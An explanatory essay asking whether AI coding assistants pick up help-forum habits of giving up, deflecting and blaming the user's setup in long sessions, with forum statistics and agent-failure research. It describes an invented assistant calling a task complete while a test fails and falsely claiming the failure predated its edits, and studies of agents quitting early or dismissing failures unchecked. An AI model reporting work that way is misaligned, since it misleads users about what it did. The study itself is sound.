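# Do AI assistants inherit the habits of web help forums in long working sessions?

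## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

The claim is that AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT have picked up habits from help-forum threads that end with no solution, and that these habits show most in long working sessions, after several fixes have failed. In such threads, the helpers run out of ideas, send the asker elsewhere or decide that the asker's computer is at fault. Assistants could have picked up these habits because the large language models behind them learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the public web. Some of that text comes from help forums, which are public sites where people post problems and others reply, such as Stack Overflow or a product's own user forum. No known study has tested the whole claim, though researchers have measured parts of it.

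In an invented example of this behaviour, a developer asks a coding assistant to add a date filter to a sales report and get the project's tests passing. The assistant edits the code and runs the tests, and a time-zone test fails. It changes how the filter reads dates, switches to an older version of a library, and converts every timestamp to a single time zone, but the test keeps failing. The assistant then writes that the filter is complete, that the failure looks like an existing problem unrelated to it, and that the time-zone issue would be best left for a follow-up. It never ran the test on the original code to check whether the failure predated its edits.

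In an invented forum thread, a user reports that a program exports every date one day early. One helper suggests clearing the cache and another suggests reinstalling. The user tries both, but neither works. A third helper replies that exports work fine on their own machine, so the cause must be the user's regional settings, and that the vendor's support desk could look into it. The thread ends without anyone asking what those settings are.

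The two endings contain the same steps in nearly the same order. This resemblance makes the claim tempting but is weak evidence for it, because a tired contractor who had never opened a help forum might write the assistant's last message word for word.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web conversations. It learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one), given the text so far. *The persona selection model*, a lay summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given the first half of a forum thread, a base model will write a plausible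 second half, which may well be unhelpful.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that to predict accurately how a forum discussion continues, a model must simulate the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. They call each simulated character a persona. A base model can produce many personas, including patient experts and indifferent helpers.

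In post-training, the second stage, developers lay text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", let the model write the Assistant's part, and adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and poor ones less so. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the many personas the model learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete that account is, but the claim about forums depends heavily on it. If post-training built the Assistant from scratch, there would be little reason to trace its habits to old forum threads.

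In an agentic session, unlike a simple chat exchange, the model works on a task over many steps. It writes a command, a program called the harness runs it, and the model reads the result as text before writing the next command. The harness also controls what the model reads and when it may stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, points out that any test of an "agent" tests the model and the harness together. If a session stops early, the harness may therefore be the cause.

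A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output. In a long session, the context is mostly the session's own history. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex. The model reread a median of about 119,000 tokens of history per step and produced a median of 214 tokens. When the history nears the model's limit, the harness can compact it by replacing earlier text with a summary. Compaction occurred at least once in 9.7% of sessions. Half the sessions consisted of a single request. The median session contained 25 tool calls, but the top one per cent contained 1,438 or more. The long sessions that the claim concerns are therefore a small part of ordinary use, but they are also the ones where the model's context contains the most of its own failed attempts.

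### What a script is

In 1977, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson set out their theory that people store sequences of events, called scripts, for familiar situations. Schank had sketched the idea in 1975 in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, which defines a script as "a predetermined causal chain of conceptualizations" that describes how a familiar situation normally goes. The standard example is a restaurant script, which has roles (customer, waiter, cook), starting conditions (the customer is hungry and has money) and scenes in a fixed order (entering, ordering, eating, leaving). Certain words and circumstances, which Schank called headers, activate the script. The word "restaurant" does so in a story about getting dinner, but not in a sentence about delivering fuel oil to one. A script can branch. For example, the customer may pay the waiter or the cashier,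 but the branches meet again at the points that define the situation, such as eating and paying.

People seem to share such scripts. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked students to list what people generally do in common situations. The 33 who described a restaurant meal mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of those actions came from just one person. In other experiments, people read stories built on scripts and later tended to "remember" steps that the stories had left out. A script can therefore fill in events that nobody reported, as well as set an expectation about the next event.

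A discourse script is the same thing for conversation: a familiar sequence of moves, such as complaint, suggested fix, report of failure, second fix, and finally a referral elsewhere. For a text predictor it would take the form of a conditional probability. The model would have learned that

P(deflection | three failed fixes) > P(deflection | no failed fixes),

and would have learned it at the level of moves, so that the pattern carried over from printer drivers to Python tests whatever the wording. None of this requires the model to understand forums, or to "want" to leave one.

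The inequality is too weak to identify a script, however, because a sensible engineer is also more likely to hand a problem over after three failed fixes than before the first. Schank used a hungry bear to explain the difference between scripts and plans. A bear that has always fed from the same bees' nest follows a script when it goes back there, while a bear new to the woods has to plan, working out from its goal what to do. *Plans*, by Schank and Abelson, accepts that nobody could have a script for every situation and that people must also have more general ways of planning. An assistant's decision to stop could come from either a script or a plan. A closing sequence would point to a script if it appeared in response to its usual cues even though the details of the case called for something else, or if it included steps that never took place. The assistant in the invented session wrote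 that the failure was there before its edits, although no command output had shown this. That fits a script, as the false memories of Bower's readers do, but it also fits plain carelessness.

### Recognising the three habits

The claim concerns three habits, and each needs a definition that a reader could apply to a transcript, the full record of a session. The transcript alone will not always show whether a habit is present, because the reader also has to know what was true. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the session ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

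Giving up means stopping, or proposing to stop, while the task is unfinished and could still be done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clear case in which the model Qwen3.7-max had to take a research project from hypothesis to experiment. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had sketched a hypothesis but written no experiment code. It announced that it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction," although nothing prevented it from continuing.

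The definition needs both of its conditions, that the task is unfinished and that it could still be done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) offers a formal rule for what it calls premature termination, which an agent breaks whenever its last output fails to meet the required end conditions. That rule covers only the first condition, so it would also count as premature a stop made because the task was impossible. Impossible tasks are common enough to worry about. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails the same test task in every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

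An agent gives up only if it stops by itself, so running out of time does not count. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit, sorts unresolved runs by how they ended. In 79% of them the agent was still working when time expired, and in 3% the surrounding software failed. In the remaining 18% or so the agent stopped by itself, and only these could count as giving up. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. It annotates 1,184 failed runs by seven models of the 2025 generation and labels 18% of them "gives up immediately" because they ended soon after an error from which the agent never recovered. Stopping there may have been reasonable, and in the other 82% the agent continued and still failed. But the researchers observed only that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible, so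 some of these stops may be giving up in the stricter sense too.

Deflection means moving work to the user, another person or a later date without solving the problem. O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why* describes an assistant that kept proposing to move leftover items into the next version of a program, when nobody had planned a next version. Stopping to request a password, or to have the user choose between two designs with different running costs, can look like deflection but isn't, because that work belongs to the user. Postponing an item because the user wanted it postponed isn't deflection either.

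Setup-blaming means attributing a failure to the user's machine, settings or existing code without adequate evidence. In one example, from a run that Zhao and colleagues examined, an agent tried to create a shared directory with `sudo`, a command that runs other commands with administrator rights. It got the error "sudo: not found", which means only that the machine has no such program. The agent concluded from this that it lacked permission, and it created the directory in the wrong place.

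Sometimes the machine is the problem. If an assistant cannot save a file, checks the free space, finds the disk full and reports this to the user, it has diagnosed the problem correctly and given its evidence, so it would be unfair to call this setup-blaming. Genuine blockers in the environment accounted for 8.8% of the decisive errors in the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

For claims about existing code there is a simple check: run the failing test on the code as it stood before the assistant touched it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, recorded whether agents did this. They had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages, and 367 stages ended with the agent's own last test failing. In 321 of those the agent stated that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It had run the check in 23. Yet in 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing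 test, the new feature passed the researchers' hidden tests all the same, so the explanation was probably right some of the time. That is why the definition turns on evidence and leaves truth aside. A lucky guess about the user's code is still a guess. (In the later stages, the "existing" code also included the agent's own earlier work.)

### Four links

The claim as a whole is a chain:

1. Help-forum text contains the three habits, often enough to form a pattern.
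2. A base model learns that pattern from the text.
3. Post-training leaves the pattern in place.
4. Long agentic sessions bring it out.

The claim holds only if all four links hold. If each link has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the whole chain has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how a claim can be plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

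The claim depends on helpers in unsolved threads often deflecting or blaming something. Perhaps most of these threads just go silent, in which case forums would contain many failures but few examples of deflection or blame for an assistant to learn from. Checking this requires reading what the helpers wrote, because a count of unsolved threads doesn't show how they ended.

Even if forum text contains these habits, a base model may learn them too narrowly to matter. It might imitate a half-hearted helper when the text looks like a forum page but never when it looks like a terminal. Showing that a base model can complete a forum thread badly would not rule this out.

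Post-training might then remove the pattern, since it rewards helpful replies over unhelpful ones. Or it might remove the pattern only from the short exchanges that developers train on. Post-training might also create the same behaviour by itself, for instance by rewarding tidy closing summaries. Assistants would then give up and deflect as the claim predicts, even though forums had no part in it. The 321 dismissals that Wang and colleagues counted are good evidence that agents explain failures away without checking, but they are not evidence of where the behaviour comes from.

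The link to long sessions also needs its own evidence, because a habit can be present from the start. The agent that announced it was ready for its next instruction, for example, had been working for about a minute. Marks and colleagues cite research in which certain conversations, including emotional ones, made a model drift from its usual Assistant persona. Drift is a change in behaviour over a session that nobody asked for. But an emotional conversation is very different from work on a test suite that keeps failing. To support this link, a study would have to compare the same model early and late in a session, on equally difficult work, and find that the three habits were more common late.

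## How often do help-forum threads end without a solution?

On most sites where researchers have counted threads, between two-fifths and two-thirds end with no sign that anyone solved the problem. The number that went unsolved is unknown, because the counts depend on whether the asker came back or clicked a button, and people who got good help often do neither. The number of threads that end with a helper saying they give up would be more useful for judging the claim about assistants, but no known study has counted those.

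### Four product forums

In *Characterizing User Behaviors in Open-Source Software User Forums*, Hellman, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 282,946 threads, with about 1.3 million posts, from the forums of four free programs: Zotero, a reference manager; Audacity, an audio editor; VLC, a media player; and RStudio, a code editor for the language R. The threads cover the period from each forum's opening to October 2021.

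The researchers call a thread ignored if nobody but the original poster ever posts in it, and abandoned if the original poster never posts again. Abandoned threads made up 48.77% of the total, or roughly 138,000. Of these, 47,824 were also ignored, because the question got no reply from anyone. In the remaining 90,000 or so, somebody replied but the asker never wrote again. The last column of the table gives these threads as a share of all threads, calculated from the paper's counts.

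| Forum | Ignored | Abandoned | Abandoned although someone replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zotero | 10.81% | 41.32% | 32% |
| Audacity | 4.14% | 43.64% | 40% |
| VLC | 31.52% | 56.14% | 31% |
| RStudio | 27.53% | 47.25% | 24% |
| All four | 20% | 48.77% | 32% |

(The paper's thread counts put VLC's ignored share nearer 30%.)

A lack of replies explains only part of the abandonment. On the Audacity forum, a few organisers write most of the replies and almost every question gets a reply, yet 44% of askers never post again. Hellman and colleagues suspect that many askers had their answer and saw no need to come back to confirm it or say thank you. That is plausible, but they did not check how many abandoned threads contained a working fix.

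The threads are also short. The median thread has three posts and two participants, though one Zotero thread had 1,928 posts. The median life span, from first post to last, is 17.72 hours, with Zotero at about 5 hours and VLC at 28.5. This excludes questions with no reply and 39,769 unusually long-lived threads that the researchers removed as outliers, so the true median for threads with replies is somewhat higher.

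### Stack Overflow and its sister sites

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *An Insight into the Unresolved Questions at Stack Overflow*, found that 2.40 million of the site's 8.88 million questions in February 2015, or 27%, were more than six months old and had at least one answer but no accepted one. Yazdaninia, Lo and Sami (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow*, reported that 47% of more than 18 million questions had no accepted answer by August 2019.

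The 27% and 47% figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes about 2 million questions that had no answers at all, which Rahman and Roy left out. Without those questions, the later figure falls to about 36%, so the site did get worse by this measure, but by about 9 percentage points rather than 20.

Two other studies allow a comparison across sites. *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) reports question counts for Ask Ubuntu, Super User (a site for general computer problems) and two parts of Stack Overflow. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) covers all 54,637 questions posted between 2016 and 2025 on a site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain.

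| Site | No answer | Answers, none accepted | Accepted answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, all | 11% | 36% | 53% | Yazdaninia and colleagues |
| Stack Overflow, Python | 14% | 31% | 55% | Gao and colleagues |
| Stack Overflow, Java | 14% | 35% | 51% | Gao and colleagues |
| Super User | 19% | 39% | 42% | Gao and colleagues |
| Ask Ubuntu | 22% | 44% | 34% | Gao and colleagues |
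| Ethereum Stack Exchange | 18% | 44% | 38% | Abdelaziz |

On each of these sites, most questions without an accepted answer still received at least one answer, outnumbering those with none by about two to one or more.

In its first four years, to July 2012, Stack Overflow accumulated about 300,000 unanswered questions. In *Aren't Those Questions Interesting Enough?*, Saha, Saha and Perry considered whether the right experts had missed these questions, found them dull, or been unable to answer them. To test the last possibility, they looked for topic tags that appeared only on unanswered questions. They found 274 such tags, on just 378 questions, and concluded that a shortage of experts could not be the cause. Unanswered questions also had far fewer views, with a median of 83 against 228 for answered ones. The researchers therefore attributed the lack of answers mostly to lack of interest.

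Neither step is certain. Someone who has answered one Java question may not know how to answer another. Answers also bring readers to a page, so low view counts may be a result of questions going unanswered. But if Saha and colleagues are right, people usually respond to an unwanted question by scrolling past it, which produces no text for a model to learn from.

### What a missing mark can hide

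Whether an answer is marked as accepted depends on the asker as well as the answer. Rahman and Roy compared 3,956 unresolved questions with 4,101 resolved ones, all of which had at least ten answers. The text of the two groups was about equally readable, but the people who asked the unresolved questions had stayed away from the site for longer and were generally more likely to leave answers to their questions unaccepted.

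The Ethereum site shows the same thing on a larger scale. Users there earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. Among questions that received an answer, askers with fewer than 10 points accepted one about 24% of the time, compared with about 75% for askers with 10,000 or more. Both groups got answers about equally fast. Some of this gap probably comes from newcomers who don't know they can mark an answer as accepted or don't bother to, though veterans may well also ask clearer questions and get better answers. Gao and colleagues likewise name forgetfulness as a likely cause of unresolved questions, alongside poor answers.

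Some of the answers were certainly bad. In one example from Yazdaninia and colleagues, a user asked for JavaScript code and got PHP. *Successful Problem-Solving in User Support Forums* (Adriaansz and Karreman, 2024), a University of Twente study, examined the posts in 50 threads and found that most threads were unsuccessful. It counts a thread as successful only if someone presents a solution and every participant agrees with it, so a thread would fail if the asker's printer worked again but another participant still objected. The sample is also small, but the study is still a reason not to attribute every missing mark to forgetfulness.

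Deletion distorts the figures in the other direction. An earlier team studied a month of Stack Overflow questions from 2014 and found 87,000 questions, of which 31,000 (about 35%) had an accepted answer. When Yazdaninia and colleagues recounted the same month, only 57,000 questions were left, of which 34,000 (59%) had an accepted answer. The success rate rose mainly because unsuccessful questions had been deleted. The surviving archive therefore shows a higher success rate than the site's users experienced, and a model that learns from a late copy would see fewer of the failures.

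### What has changed since ChatGPT

Few people now bring new problems to Stack Overflow. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that monthly questions fell from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and to 969 in September 2026. The questions people still ask there are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade a sample of Python questions and found that the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Requests for information on Reddit have not fallen as sharply. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

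Threads on the Ethereum site now end without a solution more often than they used to. The share of questions with no answer rose from 18% in 2022 to 31% in 2025, though the 2025 figure is based on only 873 questions. Among answered questions, the share with an accepted answer fell from 60% in 2016 to 40% in 2022 and 35% in 2025, so most of that fall came before ChatGPT could have caused it. In *Software Engineers' Questions and Answers on Stack Exchange*, Sulír and Regeci (2023) found a similar early decline on another site in the network, where the share of questions without an accepted answer rose from 32% in 2011 to 56% in 2020.

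AI may also have made some of the answers worse. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow's less established users began to post answers that read more like AI output, and that askers accepted a smaller share of them. Errors in the answers might explain the drop, or askers may have come to prefer answers from established users. Abandoned questions did not appear to be the cause.

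These recent changes matter less for the claim about assistants than they seem to. Stack Overflow already had more than 18 million questions in 2019, and at about a thousand new questions a month, it now gains only some 12,000 a year. Anything models have learned from how its threads end therefore comes almost entirely from threads that people wrote before ChatGPT.

### Silent and spoken endings

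Suppose a user asks why VLC plays no sound, gets one suggestion and never writes again. A model that learns to predict this thread learns that a suggestion follows a question and that the page ends soon afterwards. Over many such threads it would come to assign a high value to

P(the thread ends | a few posts so far).

The claim about assistants depends on how likely a helper is to give up or deflect after several failed fixes, not on how many threads end without a solution. Threads that go silent can teach a model that threads are short without teaching it to write "I give up". At most, the model might learn to make one suggestion and stop.

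Abandoned threads also lack an important part of the help-forum script, because the asker never returns to report that a helper's fix failed. The opening post may still list things the asker has already tried, and a passer-by may say that the helper's fix didn't work for them. In the four product forums, the asker returned and somebody else also posted in about 135,500 threads, or 48%. Most examples of the full script would have to come from this group, which also includes every thread in which the asker returned to say that the fix had worked.

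Counting threads overstates the importance of unanswered questions, however, because a model learns from the text of the threads. Questions with no reply make up 17% of the threads that Hellman and colleagues collected but less than 4% of the posts. Since the median thread has three posts, the shorter half of the threads can contain at most a third of all posts. Most of the text comes from longer threads, where helpers have room to try several fixes and run out of ideas. This gives the claim some support but does not show that the longer threads end in deflection or blame.

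Users can comment on a Stack Overflow question without answering it, so an "unanswered" question may still have plenty of text beneath it. Saha and colleagues found an average of 2.8 comments on unanswered questions, about the same as on answered ones. Many comments ask for missing details. On Ask Ubuntu and Super User, Gao and colleagues extracted about two clarifying questions for every five comments on a question. Asking which version of a program the user has is part of diagnosing the problem, so some threads with no answer contain good examples of diagnosis.

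Other unsolved threads end with a closing message. An undated complaint on WordPress.org, the support site for the publishing software WordPress, objects to helpers who close a thread with "Well, you haven’t responded in a while so I’m marking this as resolved." The complaint, *Don’t Allow Support Threads w/No Solution to be Marked Resolved. Use Abandoned*, asks for a more honest label. Unlike silence, this closing line gives a model text it could copy, and a model that copied it would be declaring success without evidence. The assistant in the invented session did much the same when it called the date filter complete while a test was failing.

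The cue is different, though, because the WordPress helper closes the thread when the asker has gone quiet, while the assistant had just read a failed test result. Nobody goes quiet like this in the middle of an agentic session, since the harness returns a result after each command. To carry the habit over, a model would have to have learned something broader than the formula, such as that people call a problem resolved once they have stopped working on it. It is also unclear how common such endings are. The complaint refers to "so many threads" but gives no number, and counting resolved threads would not provide one, because these threads would be counted as successes.

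## What do helpers say when they cannot solve a problem?

Helpers most often ask for more information. They also say that the software works for them, guess that the asker made a mistake, or suggest somewhere else that might help. Little of what they write is openly hostile.

Several teams have collected such replies. *Open Source Technical Support* (Singh, Twidale and Rathi) examines 80 threads in which users of seven software projects, including the Opera browser, helped one another. *The Reproducibility of Programming-Related Issues in Stack Overflow Questions* (Mondal, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes attempts to recreate the problems in 800 questions. Similar exchanges take place on bug trackers, where users report faults to a program's developers. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) and *Why are Some Bugs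 Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) examine reports that developers closed because they could not make the fault happen. For *Welcome Wagon* (2018), Stack Overflow staff rated comments for friendliness.

| Move | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for detail | "What are the details of your system?" | Singh and colleagues |
| Reporting that it works | "Sorry, that code doesn't fail" | Mondal and colleagues |
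| Pointing to documentation | "More information about this can be found in Section 2.2" | Singh and colleagues |
| Pointing to a known bug or duplicate | "See bugzilla bug 3081 to see what the problem is" | Singh and colleagues |
| Suggesting an uninstall or reinstall | "Uninstall your extensions and see if you can still reproduce these problems." | Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues |
| Sending the asker elsewhere | "please consider taking it up on the mediawiki-l mailing list" | Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues |
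| Blaming the configuration | "your install got corrupted because of incompatible bundles" | Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues |
| Blaming the asker's competence | "If you can't make it work, you are doing something wrong." | Stack Overflow |
| Closing for lack of a reply | "No further feedback, closing." | Rahman and colleagues |

(Stack Overflow's staff assembled their example from pieces of real comments.)

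Few of these moves are bad in themselves. The developer who blamed a corrupted install also named two add-ons and suggested removing one, then the other, which would have tested the guess. Without that test, the reply would have been much closer to setup-blaming.

### How often the moves appear

In their 80 threads, Singh and colleagues counted 14 cases where helpers needed details of the asker's system, 13 where they said "this works for me", 12 where they pointed to another resource, and 7 where they speculated about what the asker had done wrong. Good answers were at least as common, with an exact step-by-step solution in 16 cases and text to copy and paste in 15. The researchers give no example of "this works for me", and some of the 13 may have meant "this fix worked for me", which is an answer.

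These counts probably overstate how often the moves occur in ordinary threads. The researchers wanted difficult cases, so they took only threads with at least five messages and rejected about four for each one they kept. Even so, their list of categories has none for a helper who gives up, though it includes things that happened only once, such as a typing error in a solution. The lack of such a category is evidence against the idea that the three habits are common in forum text. It is weak evidence, because a sample of 80 could easily miss something that happens in 2% of threads, and the researchers may have filed a resigned last message under another category, such as a pointer to a manual.

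Mondal (2020), in *Investigating the Quality Aspects of Crowd-Sourced Developer Forum*, examined 200 unanswered Stack Overflow questions by hand and found that commenters had sent the asker to another site in 8% of them. Many such referrals lead to GitHub, where a library's developers track reported problems. This is often good advice, because a question about a library's internals may need an answer from its maintainers, who are seldom active on Stack Overflow. In 5% of the unanswered questions, someone had posted a working solution as a comment.

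### Why diagnosis takes so many turns

A forum helper has only the asker's description to work from. Singh and colleagues found that helpers lacked details of the system (such as the operating system and software version), the task, what the asker had done before the problem and tried since, and what was on the screen (such as the exact error message). Askers often don't know which of these details matter. One user who had trouble pasting text into Opera gave the amount as "About 25%". A helper had to ask whether that meant a screenful or a paragraph, which of two ways of pasting the user had tried, and which version of Linux and desktop they had.

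One unusually thorough helper asked at once for the operating system, the format and language of the files, whether they were few and large or many and small, the software version, the command, and the last line on the screen before the program hung. Other helpers asked a single vague question, got an incomplete answer and had to ask again. A colleague at the next desk could have looked at the screen, and a telephone adviser could have cleared up a misunderstanding in seconds, but a forum helper may wait hours for each answer. A long thread full of requests for detail may therefore be a record of competent help that ended when the asker stopped replying.

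Even people who post their code often leave out something essential. Mondal and colleagues examined 400 Java and 400 Python questions that described a fault and included code. They ran the code, repairing it where necessary, and checked whether the fault appeared.

| Outcome | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reproduced | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Fault not reproduced | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| Asker's claim inaccurate | 7.3% | 5.0% |
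| Description too vague to test | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The work took 300 hours, or more than 20 minutes per question. The posted code reproduced the fault without changes in only 22% of the Java questions and 56% of the Python ones. About half of the Java faults that the team could not reproduce involved code that used a class or method without defining it. For Python, the usual problem was that an important part of the program was missing.

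Helpers seem to do much better when they can reproduce the fault. Among Java questions, 74% had an accepted answer when the fault could be reproduced, compared with 21% when it could not. For Python the figures were 58% and 26%. Some of this difference may come from the askers, since a person who posts complete code probably explains the problem well too. Helpers don't always run the code, though. Half the accepted answers to reproducible Java questions arrived within about five minutes, whereas the researchers needed 15 to 30 minutes to reproduce a fault when the code needed even minor repairs. Many of those helpers had probably seen the same mistake before and recognised it on reading.

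### When "it works for me" is true

Mondal and colleagues examined a question in which a user wrote that a program could read "?var=val" but failed on "var=val". Two programmers replied that the code worked, and it worked for the researchers too. The asker may still have had a real problem. The researchers suggest that such mismatches can arise because the asker's computer differs from the one used to test the code, or because the asker posted the wrong piece of code.

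Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues collected 188,319 bug reports from six projects and found that developers had closed 17% of them as not reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at a private company to 28% for the Firefox browser. They then read 1,643 of these reports to find out why developers could not reproduce the fault. In 45% of them, the fault had been real, but other work on the program had already fixed it. Differences between the user's and developer's computers or settings explained 24%, and too little information explained 14%. In another 12%, the program was working as its developers intended, but the user had expected something else.

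The 24% figure suggests that "it's your setup" is a decent guess, but a later study found less support for it. Rahman and colleagues read 576 reports about Firefox and Eclipse, a program for writing code. They attributed only about 2% to faulty third-party software, the category they match to the earlier team's category of differences between computers. However, they counted some configuration mistakes as "false positive" reports, along with complaints about features that had never existed. Even if every false positive were a setup problem, setup would account for about 6% of the causes for Firefox and 24% for Eclipse.

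Developers sometimes close a report because they lack information, without judging its cause. The 13 developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues described asking for missing details and closing the report if none arrived within, say, two weeks. Firefox's developers set up an automatic warning that unconfirmed reports would soon close by themselves. This keeps a long list manageable, and developers don't seem to neglect these reports before closing them. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues found that reports closed as not reproducible received nearly as many comments as others and stayed active almost three months longer on average.

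The practice has a drawback, since developers later marked only 3% of the irreproducible reports as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues also describe how Facebook engineers set aside a report because it lacked enough technical information to act on. The report concerned a real security hole that let anyone post on other users' pages.

### How common hostility is

Fifty-seven Stack Overflow employees rated 3,992 comments. By majority vote, 92.3% were fine, 7.4% were unwelcoming and 0.3% were abusive. The raters often disagreed. Four found nothing unwelcoming in the comments they saw, while three objected to more than one in five. The company later gave the same task to moderators and ordinary users. Stack Overflow's *The Unfriendly Robot* (2020) reports that the median rater in this group called 3.5% of comments unfriendly, compared with 6.5% for the median employee. Ericson, an employee,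 suggested that staff expected rudeness because people so often complained about it.

*An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow* (Al Jobair et al., 2022) notes that the unwelcoming environment is the top frustration in the site's yearly satisfaction survey. Even a low rate of unwelcoming comments can cause this frustration, because people read many comments. The site's staff estimated that a developer who visited once or twice a week would see one to three unwelcoming comments a month. Stack Overflow's *Building Community Inclusivity* (2019) acknowledges that some askers also feel targeted when nobody has been rude, for example when other users vote to close their question.

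These ratings are incomplete evidence for the claim about assistants because raters were judging tone. They would probably have rated a polite but baseless "it must be your settings" as acceptable. The share of comments that wrongly blame the asker's setup could be higher or lower than 7%.

The best-known examples of hostility among programmers come from the mailing list for the Linux operating system, where maintainers decide whether to accept other people's changes to its core, the kernel. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, classified 1,545 emails about changes that maintainers had not accepted. They report that 7.25% of the emails were uncivil and 89% were purely technical. Among the non-technical emails, two-thirds were uncivil. The researchers chose these discussions because rejection makes conflict more likely, so the figures may overstate incivility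 on the list as a whole. Reviewing a proposed change is also a different job from helping a stranger fix a problem.

Uncivil emails made up 17% of the emails in threads that contained an argument and 4% in the rest, although the researchers call the association very weak. The threads with arguments were also much longer, averaging 13 emails against 5. The most common outcome after an uncivil email was that its target stopped taking part. Some help forum threads may go silent for a similar reason, but nobody appears to have measured how many.

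### The same sentence from an agent

A forum helper who writes "it's probably one of your extensions" may have done all anyone could reasonably ask. They are unpaid and can't see the machine, and trying to recreate the fault might take half an hour and still fail. The asker can test the guess in a few minutes. When a Firefox developer made this guess in a report that Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues quote, the user removed the extensions and the problem went away.

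Unlike a forum helper, an agent with a terminal on the user's machine can usually find the operating system and software version with one command each, and it can read the settings file. Its context already contains the exact error message and everything it has tried so far. If it suspects an extension or a library, it can often disable that component and run the failing command again. The excuse "It works on my machine" makes little sense for an agent that is working on the user's machine.

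A forum helper could in good faith have blamed the sales report's failing time-zone test on an existing problem, because checking would have required a copy of the project, the right libraries and matching time-zone settings. The assistant in that invented session had all three and could have checked.

Agents can't check everything, though. An agent may be working in a container when the fault appears only on the user's laptop, or the harness may block its access to the network. One Firefox developer couldn't reproduce a bug because it required an account the developer didn't have, and an agent without the password would have the same problem. In such cases, the agent should say what it couldn't test and ask the user for help. It makes sense for a chat assistant with no tools to ask for the version number, since it can't inspect the user's machine any more than a stranger on a forum can,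 but an agent that can look up the number has no good reason to ask.

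## What would a model learn from forum threads?

A model could learn from whole threads how different kinds of helper write and the usual order of their moves. The claim that assistants inherit forum habits in long sessions depends on models learning that order. Researchers have good evidence that models learn personas from text, but much less evidence about whether they learn sequences of moves. Some developers also split threads up before training.

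### How much forum text do models train on?

The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training mixtures, so outsiders cannot know how much forum text went into Claude or ChatGPT. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) noted in *Dolma* that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their data, not even its size. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes a partial workaround. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, reflects the text used to build it, so researchers can estimate a private mixture from the tokenizer's rules. But the method's categories are Wikipedia, general web pages, books, GitHub and scientific papers, so it would count most forum text as general web pages.

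Better figures come from corpora that researchers have published. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Anyone can read a public help forum without logging in, so the archive can include its pages.

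Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started from 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text and trained a small model to sort the pages by format and topic. The table shows the shares of three formats, first in the cleaned text and then after each of two quality filters, which score pages and keep only those with the highest scores.

| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
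|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Customer support pages | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

None of these categories is the same as "help forums". The largest includes both Reddit threads and the comments under news articles and blog posts, because the labelling model could not reliably distinguish comment sections from forums. Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow, counts as a question-and-answer forum. Customer support pages are mostly material that organisations write for their customers, such as troubleshooting guides, so they contain few conversations.

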